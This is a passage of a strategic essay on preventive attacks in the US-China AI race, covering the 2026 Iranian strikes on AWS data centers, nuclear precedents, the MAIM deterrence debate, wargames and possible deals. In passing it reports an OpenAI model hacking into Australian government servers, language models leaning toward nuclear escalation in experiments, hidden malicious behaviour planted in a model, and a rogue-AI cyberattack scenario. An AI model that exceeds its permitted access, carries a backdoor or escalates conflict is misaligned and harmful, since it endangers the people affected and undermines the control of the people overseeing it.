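Eight months later the same two countries, Israel and the United States, went to war with Iran. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* notes that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the aims now went well beyond nuclear sites. A state that attacks to delay a rival's programme may have to attack again when the delay ends. Israel and the United States could attack again because Iran could hurt them but not destroy them. China could not count on being able to attack the United States a second time, because the United States could destroy it.

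### The data centers hit in March 2026

Iran's strikes on Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf were the first deliberate military attack on commercial data centers. On March 1, the day after Khamenei's death, drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

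AWS divides each region into "availability zones," groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline (*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*), and 404 Media reported that about 60 services went down (*Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). Amazon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery. *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) found services in both countries still disrupted on March 11, ten days after the attack.

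Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* confirms that American forces used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the forces did not disclose whether the strikes affected them. The people visibly harmed were those trying to use banks, taxis and food delivery.

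The Guards then published a list of dozens of other sites, including some belonging to Microsoft and Google. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes a Pentagon cloud contract that spreads computing across many places, including contested areas. Balents notes that the government has not yet fully applied the thinking behind its missile-defense program to AI data centers, and warns that more than 300 of them are close together in northern Virginia.

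The attack supports a fairly high s for any attacker that can reach its target. Drones disabled large modern facilities without leveling them, and backup arrangements designed for accidents failed when an enemy hit several sites at once. But the sites sold general cloud services, and nobody has reported that the damage slowed the training of an American model. A training project could also tolerate a ten-day outage far better than a bank.

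It is much weaker evidence that a state would attack data centers inside a nuclear power. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and the United States was already bombing Iran.

Distance may be less of an obstacle than it appears. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and damaged bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine had been fighting for its survival for more than three years. Like Iran, it was already at war when it struck at a stronger power's valuable assets.

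### Attackers are usually ahead

In most of these cases, the state that attacked or considered attacking was militarily stronger, and it was usually ahead in the contested technology too. The United States and the Soviet Union had large nuclear arsenals when they considered striking China. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so its raids protected a regional monopoly. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* likewise finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The nuclear record is therefore a better guide to an American attack on Chinese AI than to an attack on a rival that is ahead.

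Two wartime exceptions come closer to China's position. One was in 1991, when Iraq, which was losing the Gulf War, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor but landed them far from it. This is the only attack in Fuhrmann's survey on the nuclear facilities of a state that already had nuclear weapons.

The other exception is the Allied campaign against a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. British and American leaders feared that Germany was ahead in the race for a bomb. A British commando raid failed in 1942, but later attacks were more successful, and heavy bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move its remaining heavy water in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

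The Allies had found a real bottleneck in Germany's nuclear programme, and they kept attacking it until nothing useful was left. They were already fighting Germany, so each raid added little to the burden of the war. They also overestimated Germany's progress, as it was nowhere near a bomb. A trailing state can sustain a long sabotage campaign under those conditions, but China would lack the most important one unless it was already at war with the United States.

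### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

AI, like nuclear technology, has civilian uses that make a rival's intentions hard to read. Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor even though it was officially civilian and under international inspection. Both technologies also depend on a few facilities that are hard to replace, such as enrichment plants and advanced chip factories.

Civilian and military uses overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. An attack on data centers would disrupt banks and hospitals as well as a dangerous project, so it would give far more people a reason to demand revenge than an attack on a reactor, which leaves most of the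 economy unaffected.

The targets also differ. Iraq could not replace the Osiraq reactor after France refused to sell it another. A nuclear programme becomes harder to stop once its engineers know how to enrich uranium, and AI depends even more on knowledge that survives bombing.

Delaying a rival is worth less to a trailing state than to one defending a monopoly. Israel's advantage was complete for as long as Iraq had no bomb, whereas the United States could still be ahead of China while the American AI programme was delayed.

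The stakes may be higher with superintelligence than they were with nuclear weapons. China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon, and even a small arsenal gave it some protection against the other four. If superintelligence brought a decisive strategic advantage, being second could be worth nothing, and Chinese leaders might accept risks that Kennedy's successors refused. The historical record would then understate the danger of an attack. It should still make forecasts of disaster less persuasive. Kennedy was sure that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, but within a decade the United States was seeking better relations with a nuclear-armed China.

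The time available to decide may matter as much as the stakes. American intelligence photographed one of China's main nuclear plants in 1959, five years before its first nuclear test, which left time for Robert Johnson's studies to reduce enthusiasm for an attack. A government that discovered a dangerous AI project with only weeks to spare might have to decide before anyone had done similar studies.

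## Judging the leader's answer and the risk of escalation

Iraq did not retaliate for Israel's raid on Osiraq, and Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor after Israel bombed it. The United States would have many more ways to respond to an attack on its AI projects. The US response accounts for most of C, the cost of carrying out the threat, so China has to predict it before deciding whether to attack.

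### The leader's choices

A leader facing a threat or an attack can give way, absorb the damage and race on, answer in kind, or escalate.

A leading country gives way most easily when its lead is worth little more to it than parity. In his IAPS article, Delaney argues that American voters care little about gaining a decisive strategic advantage and would care much more about avoiding nuclear war. The United States could also achieve most of its aims if it and China both stayed strong. It would give way more readily if China limited its own AI too, and if the president could present the decision as something else, such as a pause over safety concerns. But hawks would attack a president who seemed to submit, and if China sabotaged American projects while building up its own, a pause would look like handing over the lead.

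Absorbing the damage makes sense when it is small compared with the gain from continuing, as with most covert sabotage. Preparation makes this easier. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the race takes. But Delaney points out that China could still plant hidden malicious behavior in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use its own AI for military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work. A false claim would take China almost no effort, and American engineers might need months to rule it out.

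Answering in kind suits the United States because the exchange rule favors the side with more compute. Washington could also keep its reply as secret as the original sabotage, so neither government would have to explain itself to an angry public. But the reply might not stop the attacks, because China could accept repeated exchanges if it cared more about delaying American AI than about advancing its own.

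The United States would be most tempted to escalate after an open attack, especially one that killed Americans or damaged systems its armed forces rely on. In *On Escalation* (1965), the strategist Herman Kahn used the term "escalation dominance" for a marked advantage at a given level of conflict. A state that has it can escalate and expect its rival to back down. The United States might expect China to back down in a long-range conventional war, but China could escalate further, to a level where both countries could lose their cities.

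China has to weigh all these replies together. The table shows this calculation for the covert sabotage in the opening example, which had an expected benefit of 5. The chances and values are again illustrative.

| American reply | Chance | Value to China | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 5% | 60 | 3 |
| Absorbs the damage and races on | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| Answers in kind | 38% | −5 | −1.9 |
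| Escalates | 2% | −200 | −4 |
| Total | 100% | | −2.9 |

On balance, the replies reduce the sabotage's value to China by 2.9, which still leaves a gain of 2.1. If the chance of escalation were 4%, and the chance that the United States absorbs the damage were two points lower, China would lose 1.9 by attacking. No government can reliably tell a 2% chance of escalation from a 4% chance, so even a mild attack is a gamble.

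The leader also has to decide what to tell its rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises a US-led project to prepare for threats as severe as nuclear strikes from a nuclear-armed adversary that becomes convinced the project is close to a decisive strategic advantage. If the project pauses because its AI has become too dangerous, the paper recommends telling China and ideally providing evidence of the danger, since China might otherwise attack a project that had already stopped.

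### A public promise to retaliate

The United States could try to raise C by promising in advance to retaliate, as Delaney suggests to anyone who would rather America race than give in to threats. Suppose the conventional strike in the opening example costs China 10 by itself and another 40 if the United States retaliates. If China sees an even chance of retaliation, C is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, as before, and the expected benefit of 48 justifies the strike. If China is certain of retaliation, C is 50 and the strike no longer pays.

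The promise to retaliate has its own credibility problem, because retaliation doesn't restore a ruined data center. Suppose retaliating would do the United States 12 units of harm and bring 5 units of benefit by deterring future attackers. Washington would be better off doing nothing. In a 1994 article on what he called audience costs, James Fearon argued that a leader can overcome this problem by making the threat in public, since voters punish a leader who backs down. If breaking the promise would do the president 10 units of harm, retaliating at a net loss of 7 becomes the better choice.

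Researchers disagree about how much voters punish leaders who fail to carry out their threats. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined past crises and found that these audience costs seldom mattered much. Leaders usually avoided threats that left them no way out, and the public cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier statement.

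A promise to retaliate could also push China toward attacks it can deny. If the United States would identify the attacker only half the time, even a firm promise leaves C at 30. A president who has promised a swift response also has less freedom to wait for evidence, which increases the risk of retaliating against the wrong country.

### Contests of risk

Neither government would deliberately start a nuclear war over a training run, but either could take steps that made war more likely and wait for the other to give way. In his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg calculated the greatest risk of punishment that the target of a threat would accept rather than comply. Schelling applied similar reasoning to crises between nuclear powers, which he described as competitions in risk-taking.

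Let P be the value of prevailing, Y the value of yielding and D the value of catastrophe. If a side stands firm and its rival then gives way, it gets P unless a catastrophe happens first. With a risk k of catastrophe, standing firm is worth (1 − k) × P + k × D. The side should yield when this is less than Y, which means when

k > (P − Y)/(P − D)

| | P | Y | D | Highest risk it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
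| Leader with a modest gain at stake | 10 | 6 | −90 | 4/100 = 4% |
| Trailing state that fears subjugation | 6 | −20 | −90 | 26/96 ≈ 27% |
| Trailing state that expects restraint | 6 | 0 | −90 | 6/96 ≈ 6% |
| Leader that fears being overtaken | 10 | −20 | −90 | 30/100 = 30% |
| Leader that expects lasting dominance | 60 | 6 | −90 | 54/150 = 36% |

In the first two rows, both sides consider war equally disastrous, and the leader values winning more. But the leader finds yielding tolerable, while the trailing state expects that yielding would end its independence. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the leader should therefore yield and the trailing state should not. Fear of subjugation can make the weaker side's threat more credible even though its forces are no stronger.

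China gains less from being desperate the more the United States believes it has at stake. The advantage disappears if Americans are also afraid. If they thought China would use a pause to overtake them, they would accept slightly more risk than China, and if they expected lasting dominance, they would accept even more.

China currently looks more like the trailing state in the third row, because its policies show little sign that it expects American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, its tolerance for risk would be close to that of a leader with a modest gain at stake. American restraint could keep China's risk tolerance at that level, while clumsy talk of dominance could raise it.

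The formula shows what each side should do if it knows the risk and expects the other to yield. But neither side knows the other's values, and both have reason to exaggerate their resolve. They may also face the risk one step at a time. Suppose each step in a crisis carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, and the leader always believes that one more step will make China back down. It will accept every step, since 3% is below its limit of 4%. After ten steps it will have run a total risk of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, which it would have refused if faced with it all at once.

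### Evidence from nuclear crises

The weaker side has not usually won contests of this kind. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and nonnuclear states about 32%. They found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective, even after accounting for differences in which threats states choose to make. They think targets doubt nuclear threats because using the weapons to win a concession would badly harm the threatening state's own interests. In their view, nuclear weapons are much more useful for deterring attacks on the states that own them.

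Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 20 crises between nuclear states, which he divided into 26 pairs of opponents. The side with more nuclear weapons achieved its aims in 54% of the pairs, and the side with fewer did so in 15%. Kroenig argues that the state with more weapons expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks.

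Both studies are discouraging for China. Demanding that the United States stop work already under way would be a compellent threat, and China has far fewer nuclear weapons. But the evidence is thin. Some of Kroenig's pairs come from the same crisis, so he has fewer independent cases than pairs. Historical success rates also miss threats so convincing that nobody challenged them.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of nuclear superiority. The Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles and secretly placed shorter-range ones in Cuba, partly to catch up. It removed them after the United States imposed a naval blockade and prepared to invade. The United States had many more nuclear weapons, but it also had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and cared intensely about missiles so close to its coast. Washington also promised not to invade Cuba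 and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for Moscow to back down.

None of these crises involved a state that expected its rival to become permanently dominant. If China came to expect that of the United States, it would resemble a state defending its independence, and nuclear threats have a better record in such cases. But this would make China's threats more credible only if American officials saw the dispute the same way. A RAND critique of MAIM calls threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive," while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the real aggression is pursuing total dominance and that sabotage would be self-defense. An American president who saw the threats as coercion would expect China to back down sooner than one who saw them as self-defense.

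### How a limited attack could lead to war

Hackers who enter a network to sabotage a training run may look much like hackers preparing for war. If American engineers found Chinese malware in a data center that also served the Pentagon, they might not know whether it would spoil one model or disable military systems during an invasion of Taiwan. A state may also fail to notice an attack, and both sides could then go to war expecting to win. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a secret cyberattack may leave a state weaker than it realizes, so that it enters a confrontation it would otherwise avoid.

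Sharing data centers between civilian and military users makes these mistakes more likely. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that sites used to train and run military AI could become targets, much as airfields and missile silos did in the Cold War. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), how far an attack on AI infrastructure escalates a conflict will depend on how important the AI is to the victim's armed forces. A foreign government may not know how important it is. The physicist and nuclear policy expert James Acton described the same problem in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Some satellites support both conventional and nuclear operations, so an attack on them meant to win a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

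The victim might also blame the wrong attacker. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and investigators can analyze the material left by a nuclear explosion, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that AI-generated disinformation could conceal who was behind an attack. Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war," in which a third country tricks two great powers into fighting each other. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American lab and leave evidence pointing to China. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter without attribution, but the victim of an attack will still look for someone to blame.

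Time pressure could turn suspicion into an attack. Suppose each side would lose 40 by striking first, 100 by letting the other strike first, and nothing if neither struck. Each should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is 40% or less. If an ambiguous incident raised China's estimate from 30% to 45%, striking first would seem safer to China, and Americans who foresaw this would have reason to strike before China did. Root finds a similar pattern in a series of game models, where the possibility of preemptive strikes makes an already unstable race worse.

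AI could also give leaders less time to reconsider. *Against racing to AGI* warns that faster military decisions would make errors more likely and leave less time to use hotlines. It cites experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models showed worrying tendencies toward nuclear escalation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state that is losing ground might find automated nuclear launch attractive, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automation would make such a state's nuclear threat more credible because no frightened leader could call off the response, but it would also prevent anyone from calling off a response to a false alarm.

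Private companies add another danger because they make many of the decisions that matter. An American lab could continue a training run after Washington had told Beijing it would stop, or break into Chinese computers while pursuing an intruder. It might not even intend to provoke anyone. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) recounts that on the second day of President Xi's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. If the servers had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government was responsible. Even armed forces can act without their government's approval. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and Kennedy had to guess whether Soviet leaders had ordered it.

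### What happened in exercises

Some of these dangers have appeared in games where officials and experts respond to a simulated crisis. In the first round of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants learned of China's plan to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, an American company reported passing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to advise the president without knowing whether either claim about AI capabilities was sound.

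Their advice depended heavily on what they thought AGI would do. Those who expected a lasting advantage for whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Clark sees a wider dilemma in telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, because it could help them prepare but could also persuade them that a preventive attack is worthwhile.

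RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise began with a massive cyberattack that the US government was struggling to attribute. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants, who had to advise the president. RAND reported that they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also thought existing capabilities would be inadequate for such an attack. A government that guessed wrong could have punished China for a rogue AI's attack.

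Uncertainty can also discourage people from retaliating. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a cyberattack exercise in which participants held back from retaliating quickly in the China and Russia scenarios because they could not be certain who was responsible. One said that "we are not sure who to impose costs against." Participants wanted to buy time for an investigation while still appearing forceful. A public promise to retaliate quickly would have made that harder.

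In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, teams play governments and technology companies. Its developers found that teams playing governments sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they thought they were falling behind, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The developers had become more concerned about this. They also found that interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

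TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes another exercise, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That announcement reflects the moderator's judgment more than anything the Chinese team did. China's response to the real chip controls of November 2026 was much milder.

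These exercises are better at showing what confuses decision-makers than at predicting how often crises will end in war, because the designers choose the crisis and the players aren't risking a real war. RAND's two games also simulated only the American side's deliberations, so they offer little evidence about how Chinese leaders would react.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's IAPS article tries to put an overall number on MAIM by multiplying three probabilities.

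1. China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, which Delaney defines as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power. He puts this at about 70%.
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
3. If both of these happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He puts this at about 60% too.

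The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. The same figures give probabilities for the ways the chain could break.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
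| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17% is the most alarming figure, though Delaney doesn't calculate it. It covers cases in which China has seriously damaged the American effort and the United States either races on or escalates. The United States would give way only three times for every two times it did not.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these events slow AI by at least six months. But his second step already requires a six-month delay, so by his own figures the chance of such a delay is 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that Chinese attacks make the United States back down. It leaves out the best result for deterrence, in which the United States believes the threat and holds back before China attacks. Delaney notes that an American government that expects to give way later might decide not to race, or at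 least not to race visibly.

Small changes to the estimates compound. Lowering each by ten percentage points gives a product of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%, and raising each by ten points gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 39%. The steps also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Anyone who lowers the third estimate should therefore probably lower the second as well.

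Delaney's first two estimates look high on current evidence. If the first step were 40% and the second 30%, with the third still at 60%, the product would fall to about 7%. Delaney expects China to become much more aware of the stakes as AI advances, which would be a reason to raise the first estimate again.

### Does MAIM make escalation more likely?

The political scientists Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the proposal. One of their objections is that the threat isn't credible. Restating this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good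 enough to justify starting a war.

They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone who believed it. A state that stops its AI program loses about as much as it would if it continued and its rival destroyed the program. In the restraint condition, suppose continuing is worth 40 to the leader and a successful attack would also waste 10 that it had already invested. H is then 50, so the leader should stop only if it thinks the chance of a successful attack is above 80%.

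Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if the rival kept going. The threat could steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, such as fully automated AI research, and force it to spend research money on protection. If it rejected inspections and kept fortifying its projects, other states would learn that it was determined to dominate and could consider stronger action. This is a reasonable account of how MAIM might slow a race, but Hendrycks and Khoja also concede much of the objection, because threatening the project alone may not stop a determined leader. The danger of a wider conflict would add to H, but a threat that relies on this danger cannot also avoid it.

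The RAND critique's most serious objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could start a war over an ambiguous sign, a situation the critique calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." A leader close to superintelligence would also have reason to hurry, since success might let it block any attack. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War stability rested on each side's second-strike capability. Striking first was pointless because the other side's nuclear forces could survive and still do unacceptable damage. MAIM, by contrast, depends on states being ready to strike first. Mazarr would rather make AI industries hard to destroy and ensure that an attacker would always face retaliation.

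Hendrycks and Khoja answer, as they do to Arnold, that these dangers come from the race itself. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. In their view, agreed escalation ladders and regular talks would give frightened governments options short of war.

Racing carries its own risk of escalation, so a fair test would compare MAIM with an unregulated race instead of with peace. But this argument supports talks and clearer warnings better than it supports keeping data centers vulnerable, and governments could adopt the first two without the third. Mazarr also questions how dangerous the race is. If superintelligence arrives through many small and uneven advances, no single moment would give one side total control, and leaders would have less reason to attack. That is reassuring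 only if leaders can see that the advances are gradual. Mazarr acknowledges that a state that expected a sudden advantage might still act on that belief.

*Against racing to AGI* agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that the race is dangerous, and argues that this is a reason not to race at all. It warns of preventive war and threats to nuclear forces, and also of swarms of autonomous weapons that could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. A race would make these dangers worse by leaving less time to manage crises or negotiate limits.

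The paper sets out the choice in a table of payoffs. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 3, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Supporters of racing might value a race between both countries at 2 each. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 to reflect the added dangers. Racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other country does, with 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if it races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the claim that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

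The paper acknowledges that catastrophe might be much worse than letting a rival dominate. If a race were worth −1 to each country, a country that was sure its rival would race should hold back and accept 0. The game would then be chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each government would gain by convincing the other that it would never hold back, so making the race more dangerous could encourage the threats that restraint was supposed to avoid.

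## Weighing the deals a trailing state could accept

Even a threat that China would carry out is useful mainly for getting something better than an attack. In the opening example, a conventional strike had an expected benefit of 48 and a loss of 30, leaving China 18 better off, so China should prefer any deal it values at more than 18. The United States would lose its entire gain of 40 by stopping, so it should prefer any deal that lets it keep some of that gain.

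Suppose a deal would be worth 25 to China and 10 to the United States. Both would do better than if China attacked, provided the deal lasted. If attacking is worth 18 to China and a broken deal is worth nothing, China has to believe there is at least a 72% chance (18/25) that the United States will keep its word. The United States has to believe that complying will end the attacks, which is hard to confirm when they are covert.

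| Deal | What China gives | What China gets | Who could cheat, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual slowdown | Its chance to catch up by racing | Time, and a lower risk of a sudden defeat | Either side, with most to gain just before a breakthrough |
| Inspection in return for no sabotage | Its option to attack | Reliable warning of a dangerous project | The United States, by hiding a project; China, by misusing its access at any time |
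| Chips or AI benefits in return for limits | Some of its own AI development | Computing power or a share of the gains | China, after delivery; the United States, once China depends on the supply |
| American promise not to threaten China's survival | Its option to attack before the United States is dominant | Assurance about its future | The United States, once it is dominant |

### A mutual slowdown

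A slowdown can limit how fast AI advances or how far, and the difference matters a great deal to the country behind. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and both countries agree to halve their pace. China then needs 18 months to reach what the United States has today, so the United States would hold each new capability alone for twice as long. A ceiling on capabilities would instead eliminate the lead, because the United States would stop at the ceiling and China would reach it some months later.

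China therefore has reason to doubt a speed limit. The United States has reason to doubt a ceiling, because once China had caught up, it would no longer depend on American restraint and might exceed the ceiling itself. A ceiling would also worry China, because the United States has seven times the compute and would probably win any race that began when the deal collapsed.

States have agreed by treaty to remain weaker than their rivals before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might likewise accept having fewer chips than the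 United States in exchange for security elsewhere, though probably not permanently.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when two countries would keep to a slower pace. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one half to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

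A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of winning, and loses c. Mutual restraint is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The table uses A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 16.

| Choices | Payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates: payoff to the faster country | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
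| One accelerates: payoff to the slower country | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both slowed down. When c is 25, neither gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. But mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 35 by accelerating and 19 by slowing down. With these payoffs, a country should slow down only if it is more than 64% sure (16/25) that its rival will too. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe is not enough, and that each country also needs a way to check what the other is doing. Root also finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

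Development takes years, so a country can also respond when its rival cheats. In a repeated version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does each country benefits from ordinary AI progress. Both keep the baseline pace until one accelerates, and from then on both race. Suppose c is 10 and a round of progress is worth 3 to each country if both hold back, 2 to each if both race, and 4 to a country that races alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, keeping the deal is worth 15.6 more than breaking it. At 50% the advantage shrinks to 2, and above about 62% breaking the deal is worth more, because the cheater may well win before its rival can respond.

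A slowdown could therefore hold for years and then fail when AGI was close. Strikes on compute also delay a rival least at that stage, so China could not count on its threat to strike if the deal failed.

### Inspection in return for no sabotage

Inspection would reduce false alarms, since China would have less reason to attack a harmless project if its own experts could look inside. But admitting inspectors is risky for a leading state that intends to continue whatever they find. In the earlier example on timing, good evidence of danger raised the expected benefit of an early strike from 22 to 65, more than twice the loss from striking. The United States would gain from inspection only if it was prepared to stop when the inspectors found something alarming.

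Inspectors also learn things that help their own country. Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are so alike. In this zone, inspectors cannot check compliance without seeing other secrets. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check an AI model, they would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

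According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, the United States would have to prove both that the AI systems China knows about are harmless and that it has no powerful secret ones. Ruling out secret systems could require tracking much of the country's compute, because satellite images cannot rule out large hidden data centers. China could cheat sooner, because its inspectors could copy what they saw or leave malware behind on their first visit.

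Vaynman and Volpe propose narrower regulation through an "AI cartel," a small group of leading states and companies that would keep developing AI but agree to make military AI systems recognizably different from civilian ones. They could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on distinct hardware, or require them to show how they reach decisions. Rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the launchers still stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

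Members would set stricter terms for nonmembers, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear exports. Companies might join because governments are big customers, or because staying out would cost them more than joining. American chemical companies, for instance, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if shut out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the cartel, China would mark its military AI in return for a clearer view of American military AI and a place among the states that write the rules. Either country could cheat at any time by doing military work on an unmarked civilian system. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought small or short-lived advantages and the first country to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. A cartel could therefore calm an ordinary arms race, but it would be least dependable if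 AI promised a decisive strategic advantage, which is when China would have most reason to attack.

### Chips or benefits in return for limits

The RAND model assumes the two countries are equals, but a trailing state may find even a stable slowdown unattractive. Suppose China has only a 20% chance of being first at the baseline pace. With the same A and B, the slowdown is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 to China. If sabotage would raise its chance to 35% but reduce its payoff by 5, attacking is worth 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 20 − 5 = 43, so China would rather attack.

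The United States could change that by making second place better for China. If it promised China enough of the benefits to raise B for China from 20 to 40, the slowdown would be worth 52. The benefits might be chips, access to American models, or medicines and other technology developed with AI. In return, China would give up sabotage and accept limits on its own most dangerous work.

Which side can cheat depends on what the United States gives China. Once chips arrive in China, the United States can't easily take them back, and China could use them to break the limits it accepted in exchange. Renting China computing power in data centers outside the country would be safer for the United States, which could end the service after a violation, but worse for China, which could also lose the service in an unrelated dispute. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises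 making rewards continuous but conditional on good behavior, with little incentive for either side to break the agreement. He also warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

Recent events make this bargain look difficult. The American rule of November 2026 restricts the rental of advanced chips, the form of access that Washington could most easily withdraw. China also seems less eager for American chips than Washington might expect. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can buy under license, and attributes it to China's effort to build its own. If Beijing is avoiding dependence on American suppliers, it will accept only modest limits in exchange for more chips.

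### A promise not to use the lead

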